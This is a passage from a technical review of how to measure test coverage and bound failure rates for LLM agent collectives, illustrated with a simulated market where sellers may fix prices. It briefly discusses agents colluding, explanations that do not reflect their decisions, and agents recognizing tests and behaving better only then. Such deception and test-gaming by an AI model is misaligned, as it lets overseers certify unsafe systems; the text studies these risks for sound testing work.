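Kim and colleagues also criticize the evidence Yuan's team gave that its metric was better than others. The team assumed that certain test sets should score higher than others, for example that images designed to fool the network should outscore ordinary ones, and checked which metrics ranked them that way. Kim and colleagues reply that coverage is different from the ability to reveal faults, since a test set made up entirely of unusual cases may reveal many faults while covering very little.

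In an extreme example from the market, four runs, one for each failing combination, cover only 25 of the 134 triples (19 percent), and all four show price-fixing. The first nine-run set described earlier covers 83 triples (62 percent) and shows none. A fair test of a metric is therefore whether higher-scoring sets find more failures when the sets are chosen without knowledge of those failures, rather than whether sets that happen to contain failures score high.

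### What the studies of agents have compared

We found no study of agent collectives that holds the number of runs fixed and correlates a coverage metric with the number of collective failures found, though one may exist, since new papers on testing agents appear often. The coverage studies described in earlier sections come close in different ways, but none does all of this.

FLARE reported more failures than competing tools, but its oracle may account for that. To separate the effect of the oracle from that of the coverage metric, Hui and colleagues could rerun FLARE with coverage feedback switched off, using the same oracle and number of runs, and also apply FLARE's oracle to the other tools' runs.

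The experiment on the simulated car compared guided and random testing fairly, but its planted faults were too easy to find and its cells ignored the other cars. Kahani and Bagherzadeh evaluated each system only once, so they have no group of test sets to rank.

### The missing experiment

The studies of code and image classifiers show how to design the experiment for collectives, and which mistakes to avoid.

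The researchers would start with several collectives that do different jobs and plant known failures in them. They could do this by changing a prompt, a tool or a rule about messages so that the change causes harm under known conditions. They would test each agent alone to confirm that it doesn't show the failure by itself, and run the triggering conditions repeatedly to measure how often the failure occurs.

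The choice of planted failures could determine the result. If every failure depended on a combination of settings, scenario cells would perform best. The set therefore has to include failures with different kinds of triggers.

| Planted failure | Trigger | Metric most likely to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents hand a customer back and forth without end | each agent's prompt assigns the problem to the other | declared handoffs |
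| Sellers fix prices | model X, private messages and 100 rounds together | scenario cells |
| Two traders promise the same item to different buyers | both try to close a deal at the same moment | joint states |
| Sellers divide up the customers | one proposes and another accepts before a third objects | timed message patterns |

Ideally, the people who plant the failures wouldn't know how the metrics work. Some failures should also come from real incidents, because planted ones may be easier or harder to trigger than those that arise naturally.

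Next, the researchers would create a large pool of runs with varied settings and store the complete logs. A market run takes 280 model calls on average, so a pool of 2,000 runs would need 560,000 calls. Selecting test sets from the pool then takes almost no compute. The oracle is also simpler than usual, since the researchers know which failures to look for. They should count the distinct failures a set reveals rather than its failing runs, so that a set that shows the same price-fixing 20 times doesn't score higher than one that shows three different problems.

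From this pool, they would draw perhaps 1,000 random sets of each size and score every set with every metric: declared structure, scenario cells, state coverage and entropy, diversity, and interaction patterns. They would have to fix the lists of items, the state abstraction and the similarity function beforehand. Otherwise, they could adjust a metric until sets containing failed runs scored higher.

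The size of the sets matters for the reason Chen and colleagues identified. In the market, a set of 12 random runs has a 50 percent chance of finding the price-fixing, which leaves the most room for a metric to separate good sets from bad ones. With 50 runs, nearly every set finds it, and even a perfect metric whose scores follow a bell curve couldn't have a correlation above about 0.5. Researchers should therefore test several set sizes and plant several failures in each collective, so that each set's result is a count instead of a yes or no.

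Some metrics may be impossible to rank, because a correlation with a score that never changes is undefined. In 99.98 percent of cases, a set of 12 random runs includes at least one with private messages, so practically every set would cover all 30 declared links. That result would still show that the metric stops being useful after a handful of runs.

Researchers also need to define equal size carefully, because twelve 100-round runs use as many model calls as 120 ten-round runs. If they count runs, a set with many long runs looks better partly because it used more model calls. They should compare sets with equal numbers of runs, then sets with equal numbers of model calls, and report both.

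The experiment should also use each metric to select runs, as Chen and colleagues did. Starting from an empty set, the researchers would go through the pool in random order, keep a run only if it raises the score, and compare the result with random sets of equal cost. If a score can fall as runs are added, the result depends on the order, so they would have to repeat the procedure many times. The procedure would also show how many repeated runs are discarded under each metric. Another version could generate new runs to raise the score, since both Gay's and Harel-Canada's experiments found problems at that step.

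Drawing more test sets from a collective makes the correlation more precise for that collective only. Inozemtseva and Holmes drew thousands of sets from each program, and their correlations still ranged from almost none to strong. Ten collectives with 100 sets each would therefore be more informative than one collective with 1,000.

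## What coverage can say about failures not yet seen

Testers who have found no failures still have to decide when to stop. If they then claim that testing was sufficient, they could mean any of three things.

| What "sufficient" means | What it takes to show it | Example from the market |
|---|---|---|
| The tests exercised every item on a list | the list and a record of the runs | nine runs covered all 57 pairs of levels |
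| The chance of failure in use is below a stated figure | runs that represent real use, and an oracle | fewer than 1 in 1,000 markets will end in price-fixing |
| No failure is possible | a proof, or a test of every possible run | the sellers can never fix prices |

Tests can cover every item on a list and still miss failures. One set of nine market runs covered every pair of levels but missed the price-fixing. A team can also have good evidence about failures in use despite poor coverage. If every customer switches private messages off, thousands of clean runs with them off are strong evidence about what customers will experience, even though half of the 72 combinations of settings never ran.

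Testing can't rule out every failure, because a collective has too many possible runs to try them all. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) contrasts testing with verification, which can guarantee that a program meets its written specification for every input. LLM agents can't yet be verified this way, and Reid and colleagues recommend treating them as black boxes that lack "a theory of assured control". Testers can still try to estimate the chance of failure in use.

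### Estimating what 100 runs have missed

An ecologist who traps insects in a rainforest for a week catches some species hundreds of times and others only once. The number of species caught only once is a good clue to how many the traps missed. Böhme applies this reasoning to software in STADS (Software Testing and Analysis as Discovery of Species), treating each test as an insect and each class of behavior as a species.

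Suppose the testers run a new version of the market 100 times and see no failure. They classify each run by how prices moved and how the sellers responded to one another, and find 20 classes.

| How often a class appeared | Classes | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 8 | 8 |
| Twice | 4 | 8 |
| Three times or more | 8 | 84 |

The Good–Turing estimator, which Alan Turing developed while breaking Enigma codes, gives the chance that the next run will belong to a new class. It divides the number of classes seen once, f₁, by the number of runs, n:

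chance of a new class = f₁ / n = 8 / 100 = 8%

This is because eight of the 100 runs each produced a class that appeared in none of the other 99, so any of those eight would have revealed a new class if it had come last.

The estimate is rough for a sample this small. Böhme cites a proof that its mean squared error is below 1/n. For 100 runs, this guarantees only that the typical error is below 10 percentage points, a limit larger than the estimate itself. For 10,000 runs, the limit is one percentage point.

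A second formula, Chao1, estimates how many classes remain unseen. (Bhardwaj uses it to estimate the number of paths.) It also needs f₂, the number of classes seen twice:

unseen classes ≥ ((n − 1) / n) × f₁² / (2f₂) = 0.99 × 64 / 8 = 7.92

With about eight unseen classes, the total is at least 28, so the tests have reached at most about 71 percent of the classes. Chao1 estimates a minimum because extremely rare classes may not appear in 100 runs. The estimate is also sensitive to small changes in the counts. If two classes instead of four had appeared twice, it would be about 16 unseen classes.

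The same 100 runs therefore cover about 92 percent of the probability but at most 71 percent of the classes. The figures differ because the unseen classes are rare. If there are eight, each occurs in about 1 percent of runs on average. The 92 percent figure is useful for estimating how often users will meet untested behavior, but the 71 percent figure matters more to a team looking for a rare but severe failure.

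Böhme also gives formulas for predicting what more testing would achieve. Another 100 runs of the market should reveal about five more classes and lower the chance of a new one to about 3 percent. Those runs would double the sample, and ecologists advise against predicting much further than that.

Böhme's main example is a week-long test of libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads image files, with the popular fuzzer AFL. The classes were paths through the code, and no input caused a crash.

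| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen once | 447 | 95 |
| Chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Estimated share of paths reached | 77.6% | 97.9% |

AFL's display showed that it had last found a new path 18 minutes before the first check and 31 seconds before the second. A tester who relied on that display could have thought progress was speeding up.

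The estimated total was less steady. The figures imply about 6,400 paths after 12 hours and about 5,200 after 24 hours, but AFL had found 5,392 by the end of the week. The 24-hour estimate of the share reached was therefore too high, and the 12-hour total, supposedly a minimum, was probably too high as well. One likely reason is that the formulas assume the chance of reaching each path stays the same, but it changes during the test because AFL concentrates on inputs that have already led to new paths.

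### From new behavior to failures

Residual risk is the probability that the next run fails when none has failed so far. If the uniformity hypothesis holds, either all the runs in a class fail or none do, so 100 clean runs show that the 20 known classes are harmless. The next run can then fail only if it falls in an unseen class, so the residual risk is at most the chance of meeting a new class, about 8 percent. It may be much lower, since most new classes could be harmless too.

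Classes based only on prices don't meet this condition, because they put shortages and secret agreements in the same class. If the tests have produced only shortages, the first secret agreement will fall into a class that the testers have already marked as harmless.

Böhme deals with this by splitting every class into a failing part and a harmless part. If no failure has occurred, all the failing parts are still unseen, so they belong to what remains undiscovered. The reasoning is correct, but the estimate can be too low. Suppose a team puts every run in a single class, and each run has a 1 percent chance of failing. The team will get through 100 runs without a failure about 37 percent of the time. No class has then appeared exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate is zero, while the residual risk is 1 percent.

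Very narrow classes cause the opposite problem. If each transcript is its own class, every run counts as a discovery, just as almost every hashed conversation counts as a new state.

| What defines a class | Classes seen once in 100 runs | Estimated chance of a new class |
|---|---|---|
| The exact transcript | 100 | 100% |
| Price movements and the sellers' responses | 8 | 8% |
| Whether the run finished | 0 | 0% |

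All three rows describe the same runs. Testers can't tell from the formula which definition separates failures from harmless behavior, so they need a reason for their choice that doesn't depend on the result.

### Runs that cover many items at once

In the calculations above, each run belongs to one class, but under most coverage metrics a run covers many items. One market run covers ten pairs of levels and can cover all 30 message links. In that case, the Good–Turing formula estimates how many new items the next run will cover on average, which can be very different from the chance that it covers any new items.

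Suppose private messages were on in only one of 100 runs, and every trader wrote to every other in that run. Each of the 30 links has then appeared in exactly one run, so the formula gives 30 / 100 = 0.30. The chance of finding something new is closer to 1 percent, because all 30 links came from the same run, but a tester could mistake the 0.30 for a 30 percent chance.

Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, correct this by counting runs instead of items. They divide the number of runs that contain at least one item found in no other run by the total number of runs, which gives 1/100 here. They illustrate the difference with an imaginary program that has a rarely used branch about 1,000 steps long. When the 100th run enters that branch for the first time, the Good–Turing figure jumps from 0.04 to 10.21, which can't be a probability, while the corrected figure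 rises from 0.02 to 0.03.

They put the quantities in order of size:

residual risk ≤ chance that the next run covers something new ≤ average number of new items in the next run

To test the correction, Lee and Böhme fuzzed eight open-source programs for 24 hours, 20 times each, and kept the fuzzer running afterward to see how often it reached new code. The corrected estimator's median error was one-fifth of Good–Turing's. For the database SQLite, its error was 2 percent of Good–Turing's, but for the image library libpng it was 95 percent. Lee and Böhme think the correction helped libpng less because its runs are short and cover fewer items that depend on one another. A collective's runs are long, and one conversation can cover many connected items, so the correction probably matters for collectives.

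The choice of estimator can determine when testing stops. For SQLite, the chance of reaching new code fell below 1 in 1,000 after 6.4 minutes of fuzzing. A tester waiting for that threshold would have stopped after 7.2 minutes using the corrected estimator, and after almost six hours using Good–Turing.

Neither estimator came close to the residual risk. On four programs with known crashes, the corrected estimate was about 40 to 350 times too high on average, because most newly reached code doesn't crash. In the paper's table, the corrected estimate's error was three to 20 times smaller than Good–Turing's, although the abstract gives the gain as "one to two orders of magnitude". Overestimating the risk is safer than underestimating it, but a team that waits for the estimate to fall may keep testing long after the real risk is low.

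### What a series of clean runs shows

A simpler calculation needs no classes and assumes that every run fails independently with probability p. The chance that n runs are all clean is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* uses this relationship to calculate how likely a system is to fail over many inputs. A tester can also work backward from n clean runs to find the highest plausible failure rate. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the tester rules out any failure rate that would produce n clean runs less than 5 percent of the time.

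| Clean runs | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Model calls in the market |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 280 |
| 14 | 19% | 3,920 |
| 100 | 3% | 28,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 280,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 8.4 million |

As the first row shows, a scenario cell that counts as covered after one clean run could still have a failure rate as high as 95 percent. If a team runs each of the 72 combinations once without a failure, it can be 95 percent confident that the average failure rate across them is below about 4 percent. But if most customers use the same combination, that combination's failure rate matters far more than the average.

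For the 100 clean runs above, this calculation gives a 95 percent confidence limit of 3 percent. That figure isn't directly comparable to the 8 percent chance of a new class, which is an estimate. The 3 percent also depends on an oracle having judged every run correctly, while testers can calculate the 8 percent before anyone has judged the outcomes. The chance of a new class is therefore useful for deciding whether the collective is still producing unfamiliar behavior that somebody should examine.

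Whether a bound is low enough depends on how much people use the system and how much harm a failure does. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a customer-service collective that handles 10,000 conversations a day would fail about once a day. Aviation needs far lower rates. Butler and Finelli consider a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Observing a single failure would take about ten billion hours of testing, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

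Finding and fixing faults during testing brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, analyzed failure records from a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so the remaining ones rarely cause failures and fixing each of them helps less. In some large systems they cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and they see no way to gain confidence that it hasn't except another long period without failures.

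Other researchers agree that testing can support only limited claims. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the scientifically justifiable levels of reliability "relatively modest". *IEC 61508*, an international safety standard, recommends statistical testing but recognizes that it can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, takes a milder view, arguing that quantifying software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in every case.

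Simulation can shorten the testing if it runs much faster than real use. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, so about 16 days of testing could meet the one-in-a-billion requirement. A collective that trades over several weeks could also benefit. But LLM agents take far longer than a tenth of a second per run, and Butler and Finelli note that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

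Many collectives could manage with an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate, and 3,000 runs without a failure would support that. It is harder to tell whether those runs meet the conditions the calculation depends on.

### Whether a collective meets the conditions

Reid and colleagues discuss these conditions in terms of validity, meaning whether an assessment measures what its users think it measures and supports the conclusions they draw. They list four kinds besides content validity, which is whether the tests include all the relevant cases.

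| Kind of validity | Question for the testers of the market |
|---|---|
| Criterion | Do the results before release predict what happens afterward? |
| Construct | Do the chosen classes and the oracle distinguish price-fixing from ordinary high prices? |
| External | Will the traders behave in real use as they did in the simulation? |
| Consequential | What harm follows if the team releases the market because of these results and they are wrong? |

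External validity is the main concern for a statistical bound, and several features of collectives threaten it.

**Runs that affect one another.** The formula (1 − p)ⁿ requires independent runs. If the traders keep their memories through all 100 runs, the testers have seen only one history of the market, and one history without a failure is consistent with a failure rate of up to 95 percent. Resetting the memories every ten runs gives ten separate histories and lowers the bound to 26 percent. Resetting them after every run restores the 3 percent bound, but the result applies only to traders that start each run without memories. Butler and Finelli add that if the failure rate changes over time, testers have to estimate it for each stage of operation, which takes more testing.

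Runs can also affect one another in ways the testers didn't plan. If agents in different runs can leave notes for one another, as on the message board METR investigated, the number of runs no longer measures the amount of independent evidence.

An upper bound on the failure rate from testing applies to real use only if the tests sample conditions in the proportions in which they will occur in real use (the deployment distribution). Suppose 1 percent of the test runs have the settings that lead to price-fixing, so the failure rate in testing is 1 percent. The testers could easily see 100 clean runs and calculate a bound of 3 percent, which would be correct for their mix of conditions. But if 30 percent of real markets have those settings, the failure rate in use is 30 percent.

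Before release, the developers can only forecast the mix of conditions the collective will face. Littlewood and Strigini warn that testers can't yet use results from one environment to calculate the same software's reliability in another, and note that an operating system's reliability differs greatly from site to site. A collective's environment may also include customers and other companies' agents, who can change their behavior in response to the collective.

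Testing for coverage makes it harder to estimate the chance of unseen failures because it favors unusual conditions. A set of runs that covers every cell equally usually doesn't resemble real use. Steering the tests toward new behavior also changes the chance of each outcome during testing. In fuzzers that do this, Lee and Böhme found that one existing estimator put the chance of reaching new code at least 100 times too low on all eight programs, while their own estimate was typically about 30 times too high.

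Testers therefore need separate sets of runs, one chosen for coverage and another drawn at random from the forecast to calculate a bound. Reid and colleagues also recommend hostile tests for rare and severe failures, because repeating normal conditions is an inefficient way to find them. Such tests can reveal a failure, but they don't show how often it will happen in use.

**Agents that change.** A reworded prompt in effect creates a different agent, so the count of clean runs restarts from zero after each edit, even if the team has already paid for 8.4 million model calls. The count also restarts when a supplier updates the underlying model. Reid and colleagues suggest rewording prompts without changing their meaning to see whether the collective's behavior shifts. If it hardly shifts, the team has some reason to rely on earlier results after a small edit, although the formula doesn't account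 for this.

An oracle can pass a run that contains a failure. If a language-model judge detects only half of all price-fixing, 100 passes are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 6 percent, compared with 3 percent for a judge that detects every case. If it detects one case in ten, the upper limit is about 30 percent. If it never detects a kind of failure, such as sellers secretly dividing up the customers, no number of passes puts a limit on how often that failure occurs.

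Reading the agents' reasoning is of limited help. Reid and colleagues warn that an agent's explanation may not reflect how it reached its decision, and that an agent may do something different from what it has just written. A judge that trusts the sellers' explanations could therefore pass a run in which they colluded.

Agents can behave differently under test than in use. Simulations often give them fewer tools, tidier information and less time than they will have in use. In a limited pilot, closer human supervision may hide coordination problems that appear once the supervisors step back.

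Agents might also recognize a test and behave better during it. Reid and colleagues mostly leave deception aside because they think current organizational risks come mainly from unreliable agents, but they advise readers to follow the research on scheming, in which an AI system pursues aims it conceals. If agents behaved well only when they recognized a test, more runs of the same kind would raise coverage and lower the calculated bound without lowering the risk.

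Reid and colleagues' safety factor multiplies the observed failure rate, so it has no effect when that rate is zero. A team could instead multiply the upper bound on the failure rate. With 100 clean runs and a factor of five, that bound rises from 3 to 15 percent. The team has to choose the factor by judgment, and no factor is large enough if the simulation leaves out the condition that causes the failure.

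After release, testers can check their estimate against real use. If they estimated from 100 test runs that the next run had an 8 percent chance of falling into a new class, about eight of the first 100 runs in real use should fall into classes that the tests never reached. If 25 do, the mix of conditions, the agents or their behavior has probably changed. This check needs no oracle, but it won't reveal a hidden failure in a class that the testers have already seen.

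### What to include in a coverage statement

Someone deciding on a release can use a coverage percentage only if they know what the testers counted and how they chose the runs. Suppose the developers use only model Y for the traders and switch memory off. The remaining settings are three lengths, private messages on or off, and two kinds of demand, which make 12 combinations. The coverage statement could then look like this.

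| Part of the statement | Example |
|---|---|
| System | six traders using model Y without memory, with the exact model version and prompts on file |
| Items and denominator | 12 combinations of length, private messages and demand, which the testers chose |
| Rule for counting an item | 14 runs of the combination, all judged |
| Coverage | 10 of 12 combinations (83 percent), in 140 runs without a failure |
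| Items not reached | 100 rounds with a demand shock, with private messages on or off, because the simulator crashed; the operator expects these in 5 percent of use |
| Sampling for the bound | 300 further runs, drawn at random from the operator's forecast for the other ten combinations |
| Oracle | a language-model judge that recognized 45 of 50 planted cases of price-fixing |
| Bound | no failures in the 300 runs, so the rate of failures that the judge would flag is below 1 percent at 95 percent confidence |
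| Not claimed | that failures are impossible, or that the result holds for other models, prompts, lengths or patterns of use |

The statement reports the 140 coverage runs separately from the 300 random ones because only the random runs follow the forecast. It also gives the confidence level beside the bound. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) argue that more evidence can strengthen a reliability claim but will rarely remove all doubt.

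The two missing combinations matter more than one would expect from 83 percent coverage. Since the judge recognizes about nine in ten cases of price-fixing, the upper bound on the failure rate for the tested combinations rises from 1 percent to about 1.1 percent. The missing combinations make up 5 percent of use, and the tests provide no evidence about them, so every run there could fail. The failure rate over all use could therefore be as high as about 6 percent.
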